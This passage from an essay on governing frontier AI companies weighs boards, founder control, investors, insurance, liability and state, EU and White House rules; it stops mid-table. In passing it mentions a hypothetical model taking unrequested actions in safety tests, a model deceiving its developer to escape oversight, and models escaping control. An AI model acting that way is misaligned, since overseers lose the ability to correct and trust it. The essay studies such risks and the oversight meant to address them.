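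Taylor's view is defensible if he meant that company researchers do the technical work. Kolter also testified that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority. Still, a committee without staff has to rely on the people it oversees to summarize the test results. The Foundation can remedy this, because the company must lend it employees and give it access to models and research without charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what the Foundation reasonably needs. So if the SSC lacks staff, the Foundation's directors are at least partly responsible.

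Critics also point to the mission statement in OpenAI's tax filing. Fortune reported that OpenAI had removed every reference to safety from it. The memorandum ties the mission to the Foundation's certificate of incorporation instead, and Not For Private Gain knew of no change to the mission since the restructuring. The tax form may reveal something about OpenAI's priorities, but it does not release the directors from their duty.

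The stop-and-assist promise also survives, but it isn't a strong obligation. The company must publish the Charter and use its principles, a requirement that a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called one of the key concessions. Not For Private Gain points out that the promise isn't legally binding because it isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation. The promise is starting to matter in practice, since Altman said in an August 2026 interview that he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If OpenAI's closest rivals are only slightly behind, they probably meet the Charter's suggested two-year test, but OpenAI can still argue that it expects to reach AGI first or that none of them is safety-conscious enough. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to explain what it has done to prepare.

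### Whether the powers would survive a listing

OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a stock market listing in June 2026, as reported in Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). By mid-November it had postponed the listing until 2027 and was completing a funding round that valued it at $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026).

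The memorandum does not end the Foundation's powers when the company goes public. They last as long as the Foundation holds its Class N shares, and only the Foundation's board can decide to give those up. If bankers advised that the company's shares would sell for more with ordinary voting rights, the company could make that change only if the Foundation agreed and gave California 21 days' notice. But nine of the 11 directors voting on it would also be directors of the company that wanted the higher price. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N powers and the SSC's contract will continue after a listing.

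Selling new shares would weaken the Foundation less visibly. If the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March 2026 all went into new shares, the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to about 22%. It would still appoint every director, but the other shareholders could then remove one against its wishes with about 86% of their shares instead of 90%. Having many more shareholders would make such a majority harder to organize, which would help the Foundation.

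### Who can take the mission to court

A nonprofit has no owners who can sue when its directors neglect its mission. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, tried to enforce its mission himself. Arroyo (2026) reports in *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business* that Musk lost a lawsuit arguing that OpenAI had betrayed its mission to the public by changing to a for-profit business. By then he owned a competing AI company, so a victory might have served his business as well as the public.

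His defeat does not rule out another founder or donor winning such a case, because a suit of this kind can fail if the plaintiff has no right to bring it, waited too long or cannot prove that anyone made the promise. But the defeat left the restructuring in place, so two attorneys general remain the main outside enforcers. The trial also produced evidence that might otherwise have stayed private. Much of what outsiders know about the SSC's work comes from Kolter's testimony under oath.

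The public benefit corporation (PBC) statute lets stockholders who own at least 2% of the company sue if directors fail to balance interests as it requires. Few investors would sue directors for putting profit ahead of the other interests. The Foundation owns far more than 2% and could sue, but it would mostly be suing its own directors, who also sit on the company's board.

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which would apply just as well to a company with no charitable parent, so Bonta is not acting mainly as a guardian of the charity. He accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards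 and obstructing his investigation. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had been open about the incidents and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. No court has yet tested the allegations.

Bonta's complaint that his subpoenas yielded little beyond public material suggests that he had not learned what he wanted to know from regular meetings with executives. When he accepted the restructuring in 2025, he said that his office had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" and a commitment from OpenAI to stay in California (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). The state has a lot to gain from OpenAI staying. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered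 the public* (2026), AI-related companies there attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, which helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, but a future attorney general might be more reluctant to challenge a company that brings the state so much money.

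## The case for leaving the decision to founders and investors

Some people think a company's owners should decide, since they built it or paid for it and lose money if it fails. Anthropic's trustees and the OpenAI Foundation's directors have a duty to act for humanity, but the public did not choose them and cannot dismiss them. Some supporters of owner control trust a founder with enough votes to overrule everyone else, while others trust investors, who can demand information, vote, sue or sell their shares.

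### Founders with the deciding vote

Founders usually keep control through dual-class stock, which gives their shares more votes than the shares the public buys. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, the founder needs about 9% of the shares to have half the votes.

Meta has this arrangement, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has most of the votes. Other early holders also had ten-vote shares when the company listed as Facebook in 2012. *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* (Wang and Binnie, 2026) reports that voting power became concentrated later, as early investors sold. Alphabet has ten-vote, one-vote and non-voting shares. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together have about half the votes, but they handed the running of the company to Sundar Pichai in 2019. Alphabet therefore fits the idea of a single accountable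 founder less well than Meta does.

Elon Musk has the firmest control. Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company* reports that he had roughly 85% of the votes at SpaceX, which owns xAI, shortly before its listing in June 2026. Under the listing plan, he would have 79% of the votes and 42% of the equity, according to a letter from public pension funds described by Fortune (2026). SpaceX's *S-1/A* says that the ten-vote Class B shares elect a majority of the board on their own. Only Class B holders can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive, so his removal would require his own vote. Lucian Bebchuk, a law professor at Harvard, told Wang and Binnie that this arrangement is uncommon. Even at companies with a controlling founder, the board can usually dismiss the chief executive, though the founder can then replace the board.

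Musk defends his control as protection from short-term pressure. In a May 2026 post reported by Teslarati (2026), he said he had to keep SpaceX focused on settling other planets rather than on somebody's quarterly earnings bonus. The same protection could help with AI safety. If the model with mixed test results belonged to a company like SpaceX or Meta, the founder could call off the launch that afternoon without persuading four of seven directors, and investors could not vote him out for it.

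A founder's own life is also at stake. Jones's models suggest that more wealth would do little for someone already so rich, which gives him little reason to accept even a small chance of dying for it. A board that considers only the share price lacks this reason for caution.

But several founders and chief executives who believe AI could kill them are building it anyway. According to Mint, Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that he wanted more control at Tesla to guard against harmful AI, and that in the worst case "AI kills us all." He may well want to live and think AI is safer in his hands than in a rival's. The rival may think the same, and they cannot both be right. Fear of death makes a founder hold back a model only if he recognizes the danger and believes that holding back would reduce it. Even a founder who weighs his own death correctly may give little weight to the deaths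 of eight billion other people.

### One person's judgment

The main objection to founder control is that everyone's safety then depends on one person's judgment, but a committee's judgment is not always better. Suppose a model is dangerous and each of five directors, judging independently, has a 60% chance of recognizing this. A majority will recognize it 68% of the time. If each director has only a 40% chance, a majority will recognize it 32% of the time, which is worse than one director alone. A committee helps if its members are more likely to be right than wrong and do not all rely on the same summary from management.

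Founder control also makes companies differ more, since each follows its founder's views. That could be good if the industry is heading for disaster and only an unusually independent founder would stop. But a careful founder can hold back only his own company's models, while a reckless one can endanger everybody. Suppose four founders each independently have a 90% chance of refusing a disastrous release. The chance that all four refuse is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so the disaster happens about one time in three.

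SpaceX's rules give Musk more control than he has said he wants at Tesla. In July 2025, he said he wanted enough control over Tesla to steer it well, but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy," as quoted by Mint.

Musk's financial stake also doesn't guarantee good judgment later. *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2026) argues that investors who think highly of Musk should still worry about the lack of constraints on him, because he could sell much of his stake and keep control, and he may not always be the best person for the job. ProMarket points out that Musk, who was 54 when SpaceX listed, could still be in charge at 74 or 84. If he died or became incapacitated, control would presumably pass to his heirs or to the people managing his trusts, whom the prospectus does not name. Decisions about AI may come within a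 few years, so who would succeed him matters more for them than how he will age. If Musk died next year, people whom investors never had a chance to assess could decide whether to release xAI's most capable model.

Founder control has not hurt investors' returns. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that have listed since 1980. Those with dual-class stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The difference may arise partly because founders of the most promising companies can insist on keeping control. These returns also measure only how well founders made money for shareholders, and a founder can do that very well while taking large risks with other people's lives.

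### What Anthropic told its investors

The case for investors relies on the judgment of thousands of people with their own money at stake, rather than on finding one wise person. They judge a company every day, and if they think it reckless, they can refuse to buy its shares or insist on a lower price. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 was an unusually good chance to observe this, because the company had told buyers that its product might threaten humanity.

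Boston 25 News reported that 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's first public filing were about risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. SpaceX builds frontier AI and launches rockets, so the difference probably reflects how the two companies write more than how dangerous they are.

Several of Anthropic's warnings are about money. Anthropic warns that a catastrophic incident might do more damage than any single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, could cover, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A flaw in one model could pass to the successors it helps build and be hard to find there. An accident at another AI company could also hurt Anthropic by turning the public and governments against the industry, so Anthropic's shareholders have some financial interest in its rivals' safety. A more ordinary danger, according to NDTV Profit's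 *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, is that slow growth could leave Anthropic short of cash, because its revenue depends on how much customers use its models while much of its computing bill is fixed.

The filing also says that Anthropic regularly makes judgment calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it may get them wrong. This is honest, but an investor cannot tell from it whether the company puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.01% or 25%, or how it would decide a close case.

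### What the share price can show

Investors bought the shares despite the warnings. Anthropic sold them at $83, above the expected range of $70 to $78, and increased the number on sale from 825 million to about 980 million. The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most of any stock market listing on record, The Tech Portal reports. Six technology companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. The stock closed its first day just above $97, a gain of 17%, although major American indexes fell to seven-month lows on worries about AI (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Counting all the shares it may have to issue, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price and about $1.75 trillion at the close.

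These purchases don't show that the buyers thought extinction unlikely. thezvi remarks that if Anthropic kills everyone, its stock and its bonds "perform identically." Suppose an investor puts the chance of extinction at 10%. If extinction happens, no investment pays anyone, so only the other 90% matters when she chooses between Anthropic stock, Anthropic bonds and shares in a supermarket. A high chance of extinction might make people save less, which would lower the prices of all investments, but it gives them no reason to avoid the company that causes the danger in particular.

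Investors can more readily punish a company's caution about extinction than reward it. If Anthropic announced a three-month delay to a model, for example, they could estimate the lost revenue and would probably mark the shares down the same day. If the delay also lowered the chance of extinction, that would give them much less reason to mark the shares up.

Share prices are more useful for judging the risk of disasters that people would survive. A cyberattack that cost Anthropic $50 billion in damages would reduce the value of its shares, so shareholders have good reason to look for signs that one is likely. Even so, analysts disagreed widely about the company's value. Morningstar estimated a fair price of $92 a share, below the first day's close, while Melius Research set a two-year target of $155.

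Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested before the listing that some investors might pay less for the stock because Anthropic is a PBC. PitchBook (2026), a data company, gave Anthropic 8.0 for what it called governance optionality. It expected the score to land between 5.5 and 8.5 once the prospectus showed whether the founders would have control and whether the trust would keep its role, so the disclosures could lower the score much more than raise it.

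The first day's gain does not show whether the PBC form lowered the price, because there is no otherwise identical ordinary corporation to compare Anthropic with. SpaceX, an ordinary corporation, opened 11% above its offer price in June. But first-day gains also depend on how low the company and its banks set the offer price, so the difference between the two companies' gains is weak evidence of what investors think of public benefit corporations.

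### Voting, suing and selling

Investors who dislike a company's decisions can try to change them by voting. At Anthropic, however, the founders' extra votes mean that buyers of ordinary Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to stockholders, according to the filing quoted by Lichtenberg. At Meta and SpaceX, all the other shareholders combined cannot outvote the founder.

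Shareholders of American companies can also put forward proposals, such as asking the board to report on the dangers of the company's AI. These proposals are usually advisory, so a board may ignore one that passes. At a founder-controlled company, a proposal can appear to lose heavily even when many other shareholders support it. If a founder has 60% of the votes and opposes a proposal that wins 20%, half of the remaining votes supported it. Amazon and Microsoft have no shareholder with a majority of votes, so other investors could pass such a proposal there.

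Lawsuits are also harder to bring at some companies than at others. Google and Facebook listed as Delaware corporations, whose shareholders could sue in that state's courts. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and Mint reports that its shareholders must together hold 3% of the stock to bring a suit. At the $1.77 trillion valuation at which SpaceX listed, they would need stock worth about $53 billion, compared with $2 million for a suit over the balancing duty at Anthropic. SpaceX also requires arbitration, which stops investors from joining in a class action.

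Three of the country's largest public investors objected to SpaceX's governance before its listing. The comptrollers of New York State and New York City and the California pension fund CalPERS called it "novel and extreme" in a letter on 13 May, according to Truth on the Market's *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (2026). SpaceX still raised $75 billion in June, which suggests that even very large investors cannot demand much when so many others want the shares.

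An investor can always sell, but selling transfers the shares to someone who minds the risk less. It changes what the company does only if enough investors sell to make raising money expensive. The Star's *From Meta to SpaceX* (2026) quotes the Council of Institutional Investors, an investor group that opposes dual-class stock, as saying that founder control can keep executives from seeing the need for a change of strategy. If shareholders can only sell, executives may not find out why they sold.

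### Ben & Jerry's risk

Supporters of owner control can also argue that people appointed to protect a company's mission may do more harm than investors would. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) bases this argument on a dispute between Unilever and the board of Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed that independent directors who chose their own successors would protect the brand's social mission, while Unilever would run its operations and finances. For about two decades, the two sides settled their conflicts in private.

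In July 2021 those directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Unilever then faced boycotts and lawsuits, and several American states sold its securities. Its chief executive resigned during the dispute, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls. The directors had cost investors money and made permanent the sales they wanted to stop. Fried and Reiter call the chance of failing in both ways "Ben & Jerry's risk."

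Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, which they think was at least partly about safety. The attempt nearly wiped out the investors. After Altman's return, all but one of the original directors left, and some of the company's most safety-minded researchers later started possible competitors. Critics of mission guardians usually worry that the guardians will give in to investors too easily. Fried and Reiter add that guardians may do too much, because no investor can replace them and nobody can write a contract that rewards them for benefiting humanity.

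This argument gives investors only limited support. It rests on two cases, and Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes. The dispute may have caused only part of Unilever's loss, since share prices fall for many reasons. The guardians also failed partly because others could bypass them. Unilever controlled enough of the business to supply the licensee without the directors' consent, and OpenAI's staff and investors could take their work and money elsewhere. One could conclude that guardians need more power, though Fried and Reiter favor letting a supermajority of investors dismiss them.

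The Danish foundations that own successful businesses are a possible counterexample to the argument. Fried and Reiter reply that at companies like the drug maker Novo Nordisk, the foundation and the investors want much the same thing, so a severe conflict is unlikely. They also accept that AI could threaten humanity in a way that ice cream cannot, and they do not claim to know whether society would be better off without OpenAI's guardians. Their evidence is a good reason to choose guardians who understand how others will react, but it does not show that investors would handle a danger to outsiders any better.

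### What a delay is worth

An invented example shows how far shareholders' interests can differ from everyone else's. A company is worth $1.5 trillion. Delaying a release would cost it $150 billion, while releasing now would add a probability p of human extinction. If the company counts only its share value, the expected loss from releasing now is p × $1.5 trillion, so delaying is worthwhile only if p is above 10%.

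Valuing eight billion lives at $1 million each, a tenth of what American agencies use, puts the loss from extinction at $8,000 trillion. The delay is then worthwhile if p is above about 0.002%. The table also includes an investor who owns a share of every listed company in the world, assuming those companies are worth $150 trillion in total.

| What the decision-maker counts | Loss from extinction | Delay pays if p is above |
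| --- | --- | --- |
| This company's shares | $1.5 trillion | 10% |
| All listed companies' shares | $150 trillion | 0.1% |
| Eight billion lives | $8,000 trillion | 0.002% |

If p is 0.1%, shareholders who consider only this company's value should want the release, even though it would kill eight million people in expectation. The delay would save those lives at a cost of about $19,000 each, which most governments would consider good value.

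The delay may also hurt outsiders by postponing any benefits from the model. If customers and patients would lose $850 billion on top of the company's $150 billion, the delay is worthwhile only if p is above about 0.0125%, which is still only 1/800 of 10%.

Part of the gap between shareholders and everyone else comes from limited liability, the rule that shareholders do not have to pay the company's debts. Suppose a release could cause a disaster that people survive, with damages of $6 trillion. The company can pay at most $1.5 trillion, and the victims bear the rest. If shareholders had to pay for all the damage, they would want to delay the release whenever the chance of disaster was above 2.5%. Because they don't, they want a delay only when the chance is above 10%.

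Even unlimited liability would make no difference in the case of extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim. The gap exists because nearly all the harm falls on people who own no shares in the company, and their lives are not counted in its value.

Shareholders also have their own lives to protect. Someone with $100,000 of the company's stock would lose $10,000 through the delay. If she values her life at $10 million, she should want the delay whenever the chance of extinction is above about 0.1%. If the release had a 1% chance of extinction, she would want to delay it, but a board that considered only the value of her shares would not.

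### Diversified shareholders

Many people invest through funds that own small pieces of thousands of companies, so they would lose far more in a catastrophe than their stake in any one AI company. In the example, owning the whole market lowers the break-even point from 10% to 0.1%. It may fall further because rivals would gain some of the sales the company loses by waiting. If $100 billion of the $150 billion in lost sales goes to other companies in the fund, the delay costs the investor only $50 billion and is worthwhile at any p above about 0.03%.

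This removes a large part of the gap, but such investors have trouble acting on their broader interests. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that the directors should consider how the company's conduct affected its shareholders' other investments. The Delaware Court of Chancery rejected the claim, holding that directors owe their duties to stockholders as owners of that one company. Diversified funds also cannot outvote the founders of Meta, SpaceX or Anthropic. Even a break-even point of 0.1% is about 50 times what it would be if lives counted at $1 million each, because stock market values don't include most of what people lose by dying.

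### Insurance and liability

Insurance could make a company pay for danger before anything goes wrong. An insurer that might have to pay for an accident has reason to inspect the company's tests and charge more for a riskier model. But insurers have been reluctant to take on AI companies. In October 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for new AI risks. That would pay for one twenty-thousandth of the $6 trillion disaster. OpenAI was considering setting aside investors' money to help pay claims itself, but this would leave no outside insurer checking its safety.

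A government could require companies to buy more insurance, which might reduce smaller accidents, but insurers could not price the largest ones sensibly. Insurers have limited capital, so one facing a $6 trillion claim would go bankrupt and leave most victims unpaid. An insurer could sell cover against extinction very cheaply, since it would never have to pay a claim.

Liability law has a similar weakness, because courts award damages after the harm. Courts could partly make up for this by awarding extra damages for small accidents that might have been much worse. In the example, $4.5 trillion of the damage from the large disaster would go unpaid. If one such disaster happened for every 100 small accidents, courts could add $45 billion to the damages for each small accident. On average, companies would then have paid in advance for the damage they could not afford later.

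In principle, this method could cover extinction too. If one in 100,000 small accidents could have killed everyone, the extra charge for each accident would be $80 billion at $1 million a life. But a court would have to estimate that fraction without any example of extinction to base it on, and a company could reasonably dispute any number the court chose. The method also depends on small accidents happening first, because no court could charge a company whose first serious accident killed everyone.

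## The case for public authority

The public cannot vote out Anthropic's trustees, OpenAI's directors or Mark Zuckerberg. Some critics conclude that no company should make extreme-stakes decisions for everyone, however carefully it designs its board. They want elected legislatures, government agencies and courts to set the limits. Some would only open companies to outside inspection, while others would let officials block a model's release.

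### Promises that no outsider can enforce

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were among the OpenAI board members who voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. Six months later, they argued in The Economist that society must not leave control of AI's rollout to private companies alone. In the passage that TIME quotes, they applaud the industry's genuine efforts to act responsibly but argue that without outside oversight, self-regulation will prove "unenforceable, especially under the pressure of immense profit incentives."

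This argument applies even if a company sincerely promises to hold back any model its testers have serious doubts about. Keeping the promise might cost billions of dollars, and the people who could insist on it are the company's directors, employees and owners, most of whom lose money if it waits. The more the promise costs, the more reason they have to decide that this case is an exception, whereas officials at a government agency lose no money when a launch is delayed.

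Toner and McCauley were on OpenAI's board when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had full legal power to do so, but more than 90% of the staff threatened to quit, according to OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI Board Member Calls for Audits of Top AI Companies*, and Altman returned within days. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the new board, rejected Toner and McCauley's account and pointed to an outside review they had commissioned. Because people still dispute why Altman was dismissed, the episode is weak evidence that company governance fails on safety in particular. It is better evidence that employees and investors can undo a board's decision, whatever its reasons, in less than a week.

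In a TED talk, Toner proposed outside auditors and a system for reporting incidents, so that companies "aren't just grading their own homework." The company would still make the release decision. An auditor in the running example could not stop the launch, but management could no longer count on being the only one to describe the mixed test results.

Roberto Tallarita, who studies corporate governance at Harvard, believes nobody has yet designed a company that reliably resists the slide from a social purpose back towards profit, which the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call "amoral drift" (Board Agenda, December 2023). He also warns that if AI became uncontrollable, it would be too late for a safety-minded board to shut it down. The same would be true of a government, so his argument supports rules that apply before a release more than powers to respond afterwards. He accepts that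 good corporate governance can help until governments act.

### Consent through institutions

Daniel Colson, who heads the AI Policy Institute, a research group, told TIME that Anthropic's structure was better than OpenAI's, but he still called such structures "extremely illegitimate" for governing the development of AGI. By that standard, even a board that always chose correctly would lack legitimacy, because the people affected by its decisions never authorized it to make them.

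If every individual had a veto, every decision would be blocked, so public institutions offer a substitute for individual consent. Citizens elect the legislators who set safety standards, an agency applies those standards, courts hear complaints, and voters can replace legislators who chose badly. People who dislike a result can still accept the procedure that produced it. AI companies have no comparable procedure. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, and a stockholder's votes depend on how many shares she can afford.

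The argument is awkward for its American supporters because the United States has about 4% of the world's people, and a law passed by Congress cannot provide consent for the other 96%, who would also die if a release went wrong. The argument implies that an international agreement is needed. Until one exists, supporters can say that it is better for companies to answer to 4% of the people at risk than to none.

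Companies can also reply that Congress has already decided, since it could have restricted them and has so far left the choice to them. That would be a strong reply if Congress had debated the danger and voted to accept it, but a legislature may also fail to act because it is deadlocked. Voters can at least do something about deadlock. Democrats won back control of Congress in November 2026 and have stressed the need to regulate AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

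### Why governments might decide worse

A government with the right to decide may still decide badly, because its officials and the outside experts they might rely on usually know less about a model than the researchers who built it. One 2025 draft of California's AI safety law required annual audits only from 2030, to give what the California State Assembly's analysis called a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected to a similar requirement in Illinois because auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations," as quoted in WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

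This is a serious problem if officials must prove that a model is dangerous, but less so if the company must show that it is safe. A regulator who read the mixed test results could then refuse permission until the company found out why the model took actions its users had not asked for.

Governments are also slow. Illinois's governor signed the state's law in July 2026, but its audits do not begin until January 2028. In the example, a rival will launch in two weeks. Legislators can make up for some of this delay by setting general rules in advance that an agency can apply quickly. But these rules must refer to something measurable, such as the computing power used in training, and a dangerous model might one day need much less of it.

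Companies may also gain influence over the people who are supposed to regulate them. At the Illinois signing, Governor JB Pritzker said many in Washington were "captive to special interests" that profit from having no regulation. In California, legislators cut the maximum penalty in their bill from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis, and removed the audit requirement. They may have had reasons other than industry pressure.

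Anthropic supported the Illinois law and sent representatives to the signing. Some people suspect that large companies welcome regulation because it burdens smaller rivals, but this law does little to keep small competitors out, since its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The most serious worry is that a government would misuse its power over AI. Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon in 2026 over agreements on military use, according to Moran's article on the company's listing. Officials who can block a release could demand early access to the model in exchange for approval, or favor a company that supports the president. They might also want to move faster than the company does. Donald Trump has resisted calls to slow AI because he considers it vital to national interests, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI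 over safety incidents*.

Even people who want regulation share some of this distrust. A Hawaii resident who sued OpenAI to keep its products out of his state wrote that he was not comfortable leaving such decisions to "this president or this Congress" (*Today Headline's* copy of his essay, *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*).

A law can reduce the danger of misuse by letting officials refuse a release but never order one. Each release would then need the agreement of both the company and the government. Suppose a company would wrongly release a dangerous model 10% of the time and a regulator, judging independently, would wrongly approve it 40% of the time. Both would make that mistake only 4% of the time, so even a mediocre regulator would more than halve the risk. However, more safe models would be delayed. If the company approves 90% of them and the regulator 80%, only 72%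 would reach the public without delay. The protection would also shrink if the regulator relied on the company's own summary of its tests, because both would then tend to make the same mistakes.

### What the public thinks

In an autumn 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing "too fast." Eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure AI stays under human control.

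These answers show widespread unease, but not support for any particular rule. Someone may say "too fast" because she fears extinction or losing her job. The question about human control mentions no downside, so few people have a reason to disagree. Fewer people would probably agree that officials should delay a model for a year even if it might help doctors find cancers earlier.

In August 2024, well before the incidents of 2026, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults about AI. Of these, 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. Yet 58% worried more that regulation would not go far enough, while 21% worried more that it would go too far. These views are consistent, because a second check can be worth having even if neither the company nor the regulator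 is very reliable.

Deliberative panels might give a better guide. Their members, a representative group of citizens, read balanced briefings and question experts before answering, so their views should depend less on how a question is worded. Stanford University and Meta held such a panel in 2023 with about 1,500 people from four countries, but it covered how AI chatbots should behave, not who should decide whether to release a dangerous model.

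### What state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI safety, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as sharing a template. The main duties apply to companies that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. All three laws focus on catastrophic risk, which the Illinois bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

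California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework (statutory text reproduced by Counsel Stack). They must also publish a report before offering a new model to others, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025), and must tell the state about serious incidents. They send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but these summaries stay confidential, so the public may know nothing about a powerful unreleased model.

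In the running example, the company would have to summarize its assessment of catastrophic risks in a report by launch day. It could then release the model without waiting for California to approve the report.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and employees who suffer retaliation for reporting dangers can sue, as Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* explains. Anthropic took in about $1 million in revenue every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so a single fine would hardly affect its decisions.

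SB 53's requirement that companies comply with their own safety frameworks may matter more to directors than the fine. Delaware courts treat directors who knowingly let their company break the law as disloyal, and the business judgment rule does not protect them. Before SB 53, a board that approved a release in breach of the company's framework had broken a voluntary promise. Now it may have knowingly approved a violation of California law, and stockholders could sue the directors for the resulting losses. But the company writes the framework itself, so its lawyers can avoid this problem by making the framework vague.

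New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, with incident reports due within 72 hours. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these duties. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 has the same maximum penalties, which only the attorney general can seek. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026), the required framework must describe how the company reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively itself, and what internal governance ensures this happens. From 2028, an independent auditor must check every year whether the company is complying. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the company, according to the technology vendor Carahsoft, and the company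 must publish a summary and a redacted report.

An Illinois auditor would examine whether the company followed its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough or a particular release is wise. Incident reporting has a similar gap. A model that deceives its developer to escape oversight can count as a critical safety incident, but only if this happens outside a controlled test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The company in the example would not have to report the unrequested actions as an incident because they took place during safety tests, even though they are the reason for its doubts.

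The duties in these three laws fall on the company. None requires directors to certify personally that a model is safe, and none lets the state block a release in advance.

### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to giving a public authority a veto. It applies to general-purpose models sold in the EU, with extra duties for those that pose a "systemic risk." The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Companies must notify the European Commission of these models, test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

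Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the company to reduce a serious risk. It can also tell the company to restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, and 3% of that would be about $1 billion.

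The law sets few rules for how a company should organize its board, but companies that follow a voluntary code of practice assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risks to the board or one of its committees. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The Commission's power still has limits in the running example. The company does not need permission to launch, so officials would probably act only after customers had the model. They could remove it from the European market but could not stop the company from selling it in America or using it for its own research in California. A withdrawal might prevent further cyberattacks, but it might not protect Europe from a model that escapes human control in another country.

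### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, and to have both an internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator check that these controls work. Each company also agreed to name an independent board committee to receive reports from both and make sure the company fixes any problems.

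The accord sets no penalties, and Trump called it morally binding. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe one method of testing. A company can therefore choose its own auditor, who may worry about losing a client by being too strict. The auditor also checks whether the controls work as intended, not whether they are sufficient.

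The committee is a small change for some boards. Anthropic already had a safety and risk committee, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, which is a stronger power. Keeping the promise would require more of a change at xAI. Musk's shares let him elect most of SpaceX's directors, so he could replace the members of a committee that refused to approve one of his models.

Still, a voluntary promise can have legal effects. If a company falsely said in public that outsiders had audited its controls, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, could treat this as deception. A stockholder suing over a disaster could also cite the accord as proof that the company knew its board needed a way to hear about dangers. The accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*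 (2026), says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

| Rule | Who reports or submits to audit | Maximum penalty | Can officials stop a release? |
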